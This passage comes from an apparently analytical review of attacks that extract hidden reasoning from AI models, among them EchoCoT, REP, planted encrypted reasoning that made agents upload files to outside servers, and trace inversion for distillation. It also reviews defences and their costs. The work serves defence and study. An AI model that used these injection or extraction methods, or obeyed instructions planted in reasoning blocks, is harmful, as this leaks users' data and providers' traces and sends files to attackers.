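Isolation also works poorly against attackers who are customers, because they write both the trusted instructions and the tool results. In EchoCoT, the customer first asks the model to save its reasoning through a trusted channel. A model that ignored all commands in tool results would probably resist the attack as tested, since near-verbatim copies appear only after the first rejection. But it would still need a separate rule against revealing its reasoning to customers, whose instructions it is supposed to follow.

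Defence is also difficult because a model may treat an attacker's text as its own reasoning, which carries more weight than any tool result. Qu and colleagues relied on this when they used imitation reasoning to attack commercial models. They did not test the attack on those models without the imitation reasoning, so it is unclear how much the imitation helped.

Panfilov and colleagues planted real encrypted reasoning by having o4-mini reason about an instruction to back up presentation files to an outside server, then moving the encrypted block into a session with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked Sol for a script that adds a closing slide, it wrote one that also uploaded the file. In a longer test, Claude Opus 4.7 continued a published research run containing a planted block, and it uploaded its notes to the attackers' server after every change. Neither demonstration has a success rate, and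 the original method of moving blocks had stopped working by August 2026. The demonstrations still show that isolation has to cover the reasoning channel too, for instance by binding each block to its conversation.

### Comparing the output with the trace

The provider has the hidden trace on its servers while the model writes its answer, so it can compare the two before anything reaches the customer. The check has to include tool arguments, because EchoCoT puts the copied reasoning there.

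Exact matching looks for stretches of text that occur in both the model's hidden reasoning and its output. It takes little compute and is easy to explain to a customer whose output the provider blocks. Its main weakness is that a reworded copy of the reasoning can get through.

An output filter that checks for text copied from the reasoning trace can also block legitimate answers. Suppose a model drafts a 400-token program in a 5,000-token trace and then gives the user the same program. A filter that detects long matching passages might block this correct answer. A filter that measures how much of the trace appears in the output would let it through, because the program is only 8% of the trace. But the second filter would also miss a leaked password, which is a tiny share of any trace, so it is better suited to preventing distillation than to protecting users' privacy.

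Measurements of Qu and colleagues' attack give a rough idea of what threshold such a filter could use. Invented accounts of the reasoning reproduced 9% to 16% of the trace in exact stretches on average, while a near-verbatim copy reproduces at least 90%. But many results fall in between. The best version of EchoCoT recovered 49.5% of the trace's tokens from Qwen3.5-Plus on average, although only 30.8% of attempts were near-verbatim. A filter set at 90% would let most of those partial copies through.

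A classifier could catch reworded copies by comparing meaning. This is harder than it sounds, because a good explanation of an answer contains many of the same steps as the reasoning behind it. Lu and colleagues did not build a filter, but they scored Qwen3-14B's visible text against its trace in several ways, once without REP's examples and once with them:

| Score | What it compares | Without examples | With REP |
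|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Order and choice of words | 0.154 | 0.730 |
| BERTScore | Meaning of words in context | 0.423 | 0.849 |
| AlignScore | Factual agreement | 0.322 | 0.816 |
| MENLI | Whether one text implies the other | 0.599 | 0.885 |
| Step F1 | Matching reasoning steps | 0.654 | 0.980 |

ROUGE-L separates leaks from ordinary explanations most clearly, with a score almost five times as high under REP, while Step F1 is only 1.5 times as high. A filter based on shared steps would therefore probably either miss more leaks or block more ordinary explanations. These scores are averages for one model, so they don't give a false-alarm rate, which would require scores for many individual answers to people who were not attacking the model.

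The extraction studies do not report how many attacks filters catch or how many ordinary requests they block. Panfilov and colleagues only mention input filters and output filters that match substrings among the defences a direct attack would have to get past. Anthropic's refusals for suspected reasoning extraction have a similar purpose, and its warning to developers about the wording of tool descriptions suggests that legitimate applications sometimes trigger these refusals.

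A provider can also look for attacks across many requests. Panfilov and colleagues suggest flagging accounts that submit the same encrypted reasoning in different sessions or cause unusually many decryption errors. EchoCoT would show neither sign because it keeps each encrypted block in its own conversation. A scratchpad that rejects notes in thousands of sessions might be just as conspicuous, but nobody has tested whether a monitor could distinguish it from a badly written application.

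### Hiding the token counts

EchoCoT uses the reported number of reasoning tokens first to search for effective rejection messages and later to choose the best of the extracted texts. Hiding the count gives the attacker less information for both steps, but it doesn't make the model less likely to copy its reasoning.

Hiding only the reasoning token count is a weak defence because customers can estimate it from the total. Suppose the API reports a total of 3,500 tokens, and the customer counts 500 in their own messages and 1,000 in the visible output. The other 2,000 must be reasoning. If the customer's tokenizer is off by 10% on those 1,500 visible tokens, the estimate is off by 150 tokens, or 7.5%. After a new search using such estimates, the attack succeeded 30.3% of the time on average.

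Qu and colleagues next removed the total as well. They assumed the attacker could no longer search and had to fall back on the hand-written rejections. The attacker could still pick the last extracted text, the longest one, or the one that shared the most words with the summary. These rules had average success rates of 15.0%, 12.0% and 13.7%, respectively, which are too close to show that one rule is better.

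Most of this apparently large improvement on 46.0% comes from the assumption about the search. On the full test set of 360 questions, the hand-written rejections succeeded only 19.5% of the time on average, with every count visible. Hiding the counts therefore seems to lower the attacker's success rate by between four and eight percentage points, plus whatever they would have gained by searching. An attacker who had finished the search before the provider hid the counts could keep using the messages they had found. The researchers did not test this case, which is the one a provider would face if it hid the counts now.

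In the third version, the API reports a false count:

reported count = true count × (1 ± ε)

For each request, the API picks a percentage at random from a range, then adds or subtracts that share of the token count with equal probability. With a range of 20% to 30%, it would report a 2,000-token trace as having 1,400 to 1,600 tokens or 2,400 to 2,600.

Errors of up to 10% in the count probably offered little protection, even though the success rate fell from 46.0% to 17.0%. The false count affects only the choice among three texts, and an error that small should rarely change which one looks best. The rate more likely fell because this test also used the hand-written rejections. The paper does not specify the messages, but the rates of 31%, 1% and 19% are close to the 36.1%, 1.7% and 20.8% that the hand-written versions achieved without a defence. The attacker in this test also didn't know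 that the count was false.

Javaheri and colleagues found that OpenAI rounds its token count for GPT-5 mini. For a 2,000-token trace, the rounding changes the count by about 3% at most, which is too little to make it hard to tell a full copy from a summary.

Hiding the number also leaves other signs of length, such as response times and the size of encrypted reasoning blocks. A provider would have to disguise these too, for instance by padding every block to a standard size.

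Much of the harm from hiding the token count would fall on honest customers. They pay for reasoning they can't see, and the count is their only way to check the charge or find out which requests are expensive. Outside researchers would also lose their main test of whether an extracted trace is complete.

### Deleting the reasoning

Deleting the reasoning trace after the first tool call was the only defence that stopped every near-verbatim copy. The models could no longer copy the trace, but they could still write a new explanation from the visible conversation and the tool result.

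Qu and colleagues treat this as an ideal limit rather than a practical defence, because agents depend on their earlier reasoning. If Maria's assistant works out which appointments it can move and then looks up Tom's address, it still needs that plan when the address arrives. Without the plan, it has to reason through the calendar again after every tool call, which takes time and tokens, and the new plan may contradict the first.

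The researchers did not measure this harm, and it may vary widely between tasks. According to OpenAI, performance on most tasks does not drop when its older Chat Completions interface discards the reasoning. A provider could therefore delete reasoning for short tasks with only modest harm, but the harm would probably be too great for an agent that works for hours.

The result of zero also has a small limitation, because the model writes its first note before the deletion. No first note was a near-verbatim copy, but the attacker's search had only tried to improve the later messages.

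Deleting reasoning at the end of each turn is less disruptive. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this, and recent Qwen models offer it as a setting. This stops a customer from extracting old reasoning in a later message, but it has no effect on EchoCoT, which finishes within one turn. Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI instead keep reasoning from earlier turns.

Deletion also can't stop a model from reasoning outside its hidden trace. Luo and colleagues switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden reasoning and had the model write its working in a tool instead. It solved 90% of 100 programming problems, the same share as with hidden reasoning, compared with 47% when it had neither. The customer received working that helped the model, and there was no hidden trace to delete or match against the output.

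### What each defence costs

Qu and colleagues recommend combining several of these defences, but they tested each one separately, so it is unclear how much a second would add. An output filter might complement a system prompt well, because it would catch reasoning that the model repeats despite the prompt. Hiding token counts would probably add the least protection against an attacker who already has effective messages.

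| Defence | Attack tested | Result | Adaptive test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive system prompt | EchoCoT on three open-weight models | Near-verbatim copies fell from 46.0% to 5.0% | Yes: 9.7% on average, 29% on DeepSeek | Effect on ordinary tool use unknown |
| Additional prompt-level defences | REP on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B | No consistent change in similarity | No | Almost no change in matching answers |
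| SecAlign-style training | REP on Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B | Similarity fell from 0.482 to 0.154 and from 0.640 to 0.160 | No | Matching answers fell from 33.8% to 13.3% and from 33.1% to 16.7% |
| Warning and tags around web text | Theft of a planted secret from an agent on Qwen2.5 7B | Attempts to send it fell from 100% to 56.7% | No | Unknown |
| Split between planner and reader | None for reasoning | Unknown | No | The planner can't adapt to what the data contains |
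| Output filter that compares text with the trace | None | Unknown | No | Can block answers that properly repeat part of the trace |
| Hidden reasoning-token count | EchoCoT on three open-weight models | 14.7% | Yes: 30.3% | Customers can't easily check charges for reasoning |
| All token counts hidden | EchoCoT on three open-weight models | 12.0% to 15.0% | No | Customers can't check token charges at all |
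| False reasoning-token count | EchoCoT on three open-weight models | 13.0% to 17.0% | No | Customers receive wrong usage figures |
| Reasoning deleted after the first tool call | EchoCoT on three open-weight models | 0% | No | Agents have to work out their plans again |

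## Does hiding the reasoning protect what the model can do?

Even if a provider stopped every leak of its hidden traces, it would still sell answers, and usually summaries. A competitor can have another model write new traces from those answers and summaries, then train on the new traces. How well hiding the real traces protects the provider's investment therefore depends on how much worse the substitutes are for training.

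### Writing a trace from the answer

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to write such substitutes. They call the method trace inversion, and it has three stages:

1. The attacker collects traces and answers from a surrogate, a model whose reasoning is readable, and has another model summarise each trace in the commercial provider's style. The attacker then trains an inversion model to recreate the trace from the question, the answer and the summary.
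2. The attacker sends new questions to the commercial model and gives its answers and summaries to the inversion model, which writes a trace for each.
3. The attacker trains a student model on the questions, the invented traces and the commercial model's answers.

The first stage minimises the average of

loss = −log p(surrogate's trace | question, answer, summary)

The loss is low when the inversion model assigns a high probability to the surrogate's real trace. If the commercial model doesn't provide summaries, the attacker trains the inversion model without them.

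The invented traces differ from the real ones. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the target because its traces are readable. An inversion model trained on a much weaker surrogate wrote traces averaging 4,972 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the real ones. The ROUGE-L score between the invented and real traces was only about 0.25.

They then used GPT-5.4 mini as the source. Answers and summaries for 10,000 questions cost $173. The student in this table is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the weak surrogate is a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1:

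| Student's training data | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Weak surrogate's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Inverted traces, weak surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| Inverted traces, R1 as surrogate, no summaries | 71.8% | 41.6% |

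Training on inverted traces gave a best MATH500 score of 76.0%, 7.6 points higher than training on answers alone. But training on answers alone made the student slightly worse, so the gain over the untrained student is only 4.8 points. With 500 problems, a score near 76% can vary by almost four points either way by chance.

It is also unclear how much of that gain came from GPT-5.4 mini. R1 is about as good at MATH500 as GPT-5.4 mini, and an attacker who has R1's traces can train on them directly. On JEEBench, this worked as well as training on inverted traces. It worked better for a second student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 59.6% on MATH500 with R1's traces and 52.4% with inverted ones.

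The results with the weak surrogate are better evidence that the attack takes something from the commercial model. Training on the surrogate's own traces made the Qwen student worse, but training on the inverted traces made it better than the untrained student on both tests, so the improvement probably came from the information in GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries.

Only the experiment on R1 allows a comparison with the target's real traces. On JEEBench, inverted traces from the weak surrogate raised the Qwen student's score from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half the improvement from R1's real traces, which raised it to 43.7%. MATH500 is less informative because even the real traces raised the score by only one point.

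### Real, exposed and invented traces

Lu and colleagues trained the same student on several kinds of data from Qwen3-14B, using 10,000 questions. Their exposed traces came from REP, the attack with worked examples. JEEBench here covers only the maths questions:

| Student's training data | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | JEEBench maths | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 2.2% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
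| Real traces | 70.3% | 13.3% | 48.5% | 14.7% |
| Exposed traces, all parseable | 72.4% | 13.3% | 33.5% | 18.3% |
| Exposed traces, correct answers only | 75.8% | 13.3% | 35.2% | 19.0% |
| Summaries of the traces | 69.3% | 8.9% | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| Inverted traces | 72.0% | 20.0% | 23.9% | 2.6% |
| Answers only | 25.5% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 17.6% |

According to the paper, a student model trained on exposed traces scores 96.7% as high as one trained on real traces, averaged over five tests and two source models. By the same calculation, the student scores about 80% before training on any traces. Despite the high average, the gap is large on JEEBench maths, where real traces raised the score by 16.3 points and the best exposed traces raised it by 3.0.

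Training on inverted traces gave the student the highest score on AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems, but made it worse at JEEBench maths and much worse at programming. Zhang and colleagues had found an improvement on the full JEEBench, which also includes physics and chemistry. The two teams used different source models and training recipes, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

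Lu and colleagues also chose the version of each student with the largest total improvement on these same tests. This makes all the trained students look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

### Why answers alone scored 25%

The student trained on Qwen3-14B's answers fell from 71.0% to 25.5% on MATH500, most likely because those answers contained no working. The system prompt in the REP experiments instructed the source model to write only the final answer outside its trace, which for a maths problem may be a single number. Training on thousands of such examples would teach the student to state a result immediately instead of working step by step, as it needs to do for harder problems.

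The programming score fits this explanation, because it did not fall and the answer to a programming problem is a complete program. The JEEBench maths score fits less well because it also hardly changed, though some of those questions are multiple choice and so easier to guess.

In Zhang and colleagues' work, an "answer" can include some reasoning. Their example from GPT-5.4 mini is a short worked solution that sets up an equation and solves it line by line. This reasoning may be why Qwen still scored 68.4% after training on such answers. But training on the same answers lowered Llama's score from 42.1% to 13.0%, so the effect also depends on the student model.

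The baselines of 68.4% and 25.5% can't be compared directly because the answers came from different models in different forms, and Zhang and colleagues trained for three passes over the data while Lu and colleagues trained for five. Compared with the untrained student, both attacks add 4.8 points on MATH500. Subtracting each baseline from the score of the best attack in the table would instead suggest that exposed traces add 50 points and inverted traces fewer than eight.

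### What happens after more training

Most studies of distillation test the student right after it learns from the traces. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a serious competitor would continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Rough traces may be enough to show the student approaches it would rarely find by itself, and reinforcement learning then makes it use them more reliably.

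They tested this with an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B, and a small student, Llama-3.2-3B. A weak model expanded short summaries of the teacher's reasoning into full-length traces. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on these scored 14.9% on average over three maths tests, compared with 19.8% for real traces. After it, the gap had disappeared on the two harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH500:

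| Training before reinforcement learning | Minerva Math | MATH500 | GSM8K (easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 14.8% | 40.7% |
| Real traces | 23.6% | 19.4% | 48.7% |
| Expanded summaries | 22.5% | 21.0% | 36.7% |

The gain depended on both the summaries and their expansion. Traces that the weak model wrote without summaries gave no benefit after reinforcement learning, and neither did the unexpanded summaries.

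Expanded summaries also roughly matched extracted traces for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The student averaged 29.1% over the three tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6's extracted traces and 28.8% with GPT-5 mini's, compared with 24.3% with reinforcement learning alone.

These results apply only to maths and to students with at most 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 students performed equally well with real traces, expanded summaries or no distillation, so the test could not distinguish between the three approaches. With the open teacher, a small gap in favour of real traces appeared after a second round of training on harder problems (26.1% to 23.5% on Minerva Math). Real traces may therefore help a competitor more than summaries do if it trains for longer.

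### Making visible reasoning harder to learn from

A provider could show its model's reasoning but alter it to be less useful for training another model, called a student. Antidistillation sampling does this as the provider's model generates the reasoning. It favours words that should make a student trained on the text perform worse, and it estimates this effect with a stand-in student.

Javaheri and colleagues tested it with a student of half a billion parameters. Stronger alteration also made the teacher itself less accurate:

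| Traces used for training | Teacher's relative loss of accuracy | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Unaltered | None | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Slightly altered | 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| Moderately altered | 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Heavily altered | 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

The defence appears to work until reinforcement learning removes the difference between training the student on unaltered traces and on moderately altered ones. But by the end, distillation from unaltered traces had added only 0.3 points compared with no distillation, so the defence had little to protect in this test.

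With Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, the defence still worked after reinforcement learning. The student scored 27.9% with unaltered traces, 24.3% with none and 22.3% with slightly altered ones. But the teacher again lost 10% of its accuracy, and Javaheri and colleagues suspect that the student did worse simply because its teacher was worse. They consider even that loss too high for a commercial product.

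Newer work tries to reduce the harm to honest users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows that antidistillation sampling can leave mixed languages and broken fragments in a trace, and proposes a method that keeps the text fluent. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that most tests of such defenses assume a student that learns equally from all the altered traces, while a realistic attacker can filter them or give more weight to the most useful ones. An attacker could also ignore the altered traces and apply trace inversion to the answers.

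Javaheri and colleagues place more hope in defences that look for suspicious patterns across many requests. A single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or a competitor, and removing steps from the proof would harm both. Thousands of related requests may be easier to recognise, but attackers reportedly spread them over many accounts and locations. Blocking a whole subject can also work, where the danger justifies it. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which Javaheri and colleagues cite, a rival tried to copy Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills but failed because the model refused to answer questions on the subject.

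### The case for hiding reasoning

On JEEBench, the student model learned more from real traces than from substitutes in both studies, which is the best evidence that hiding the reasoning protects something valuable. Distillation attempts also seem to be common. Javaheri and colleagues cite a September 2026 advisory in which three US agencies accuse AI companies based in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

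Hiding the reasoning makes it harder to copy a model's abilities by training a student model on its outputs, but the results after reinforcement learning suggest that it may not prevent much of the student's gain. Summaries and worked answers provide a large part of what a student can learn, and a provider can't remove them without making its product worse.

Traces can also contain harmful content, which is a reason to hide them even if there are better substitutes for them as training data. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why certain cars are easy to steal, but to output only advice for manufacturers. The visible answer was harmless, but the decoded trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. This is a single example about a well-publicised problem, so it illustrates the risk but doesn't show how serious it is.

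A provider could instead train the model to avoid harmful material in its trace, but Panfilov and colleagues warn that such training can make traces less useful for detecting bad behaviour. If the trace stays hidden, the provider can leave the reasoning alone and filter only the answer.

### The case for showing it

When reasoning is hidden, users can't check what an agent has recorded about them. Panfilov and colleagues found 64 private items that appeared only in the encrypted parts of published logs. If the traces had been readable, the owners could have searched for these items and removed them, but anyone reading a carelessly published log would have seen them immediately. Showing the reasoning therefore mainly helps users who check their logs before sharing them. Hiding it also prevents users from seeing a malicious instruction planted in an encrypted block.

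Reasoning summaries, which are supposed to give users some insight, can misrepresent the trace. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the correct answer to the geometry problem, 60, before calculating, then attributed the problem to a 2019 competition and considered other answers. The summary doesn't show that the model may have remembered the answer, which someone using the problem to measure mathematical ability would want to know.

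A readable summary can also hide reasoning that people would struggle to follow. Panfilov and colleagues decoded a GPT-5 trace full of repeated words and sentence fragments, and found such text more often in GPT models than in Claude or Gemini. They report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but give no rate, so it is unclear how often users are misled.

If only the provider can read the traces, outsiders have to trust it to find and report problems. Panfilov and colleagues argue that, on safety grounds alone, letting users see the full reasoning would be better, because many more people could notice suspicious behaviour.

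A provider can't easily tell an honest customer from a competitor, and both would receive the same text. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could tell users when personal information has entered the hidden reasoning, without revealing the trace. They also suggest that providers stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, which should be less valuable to competitors. But Javaheri and colleagues note that distillation campaigns have already targeted smaller commercial models, including the ones in their own tests, so older models may still be worth copying.
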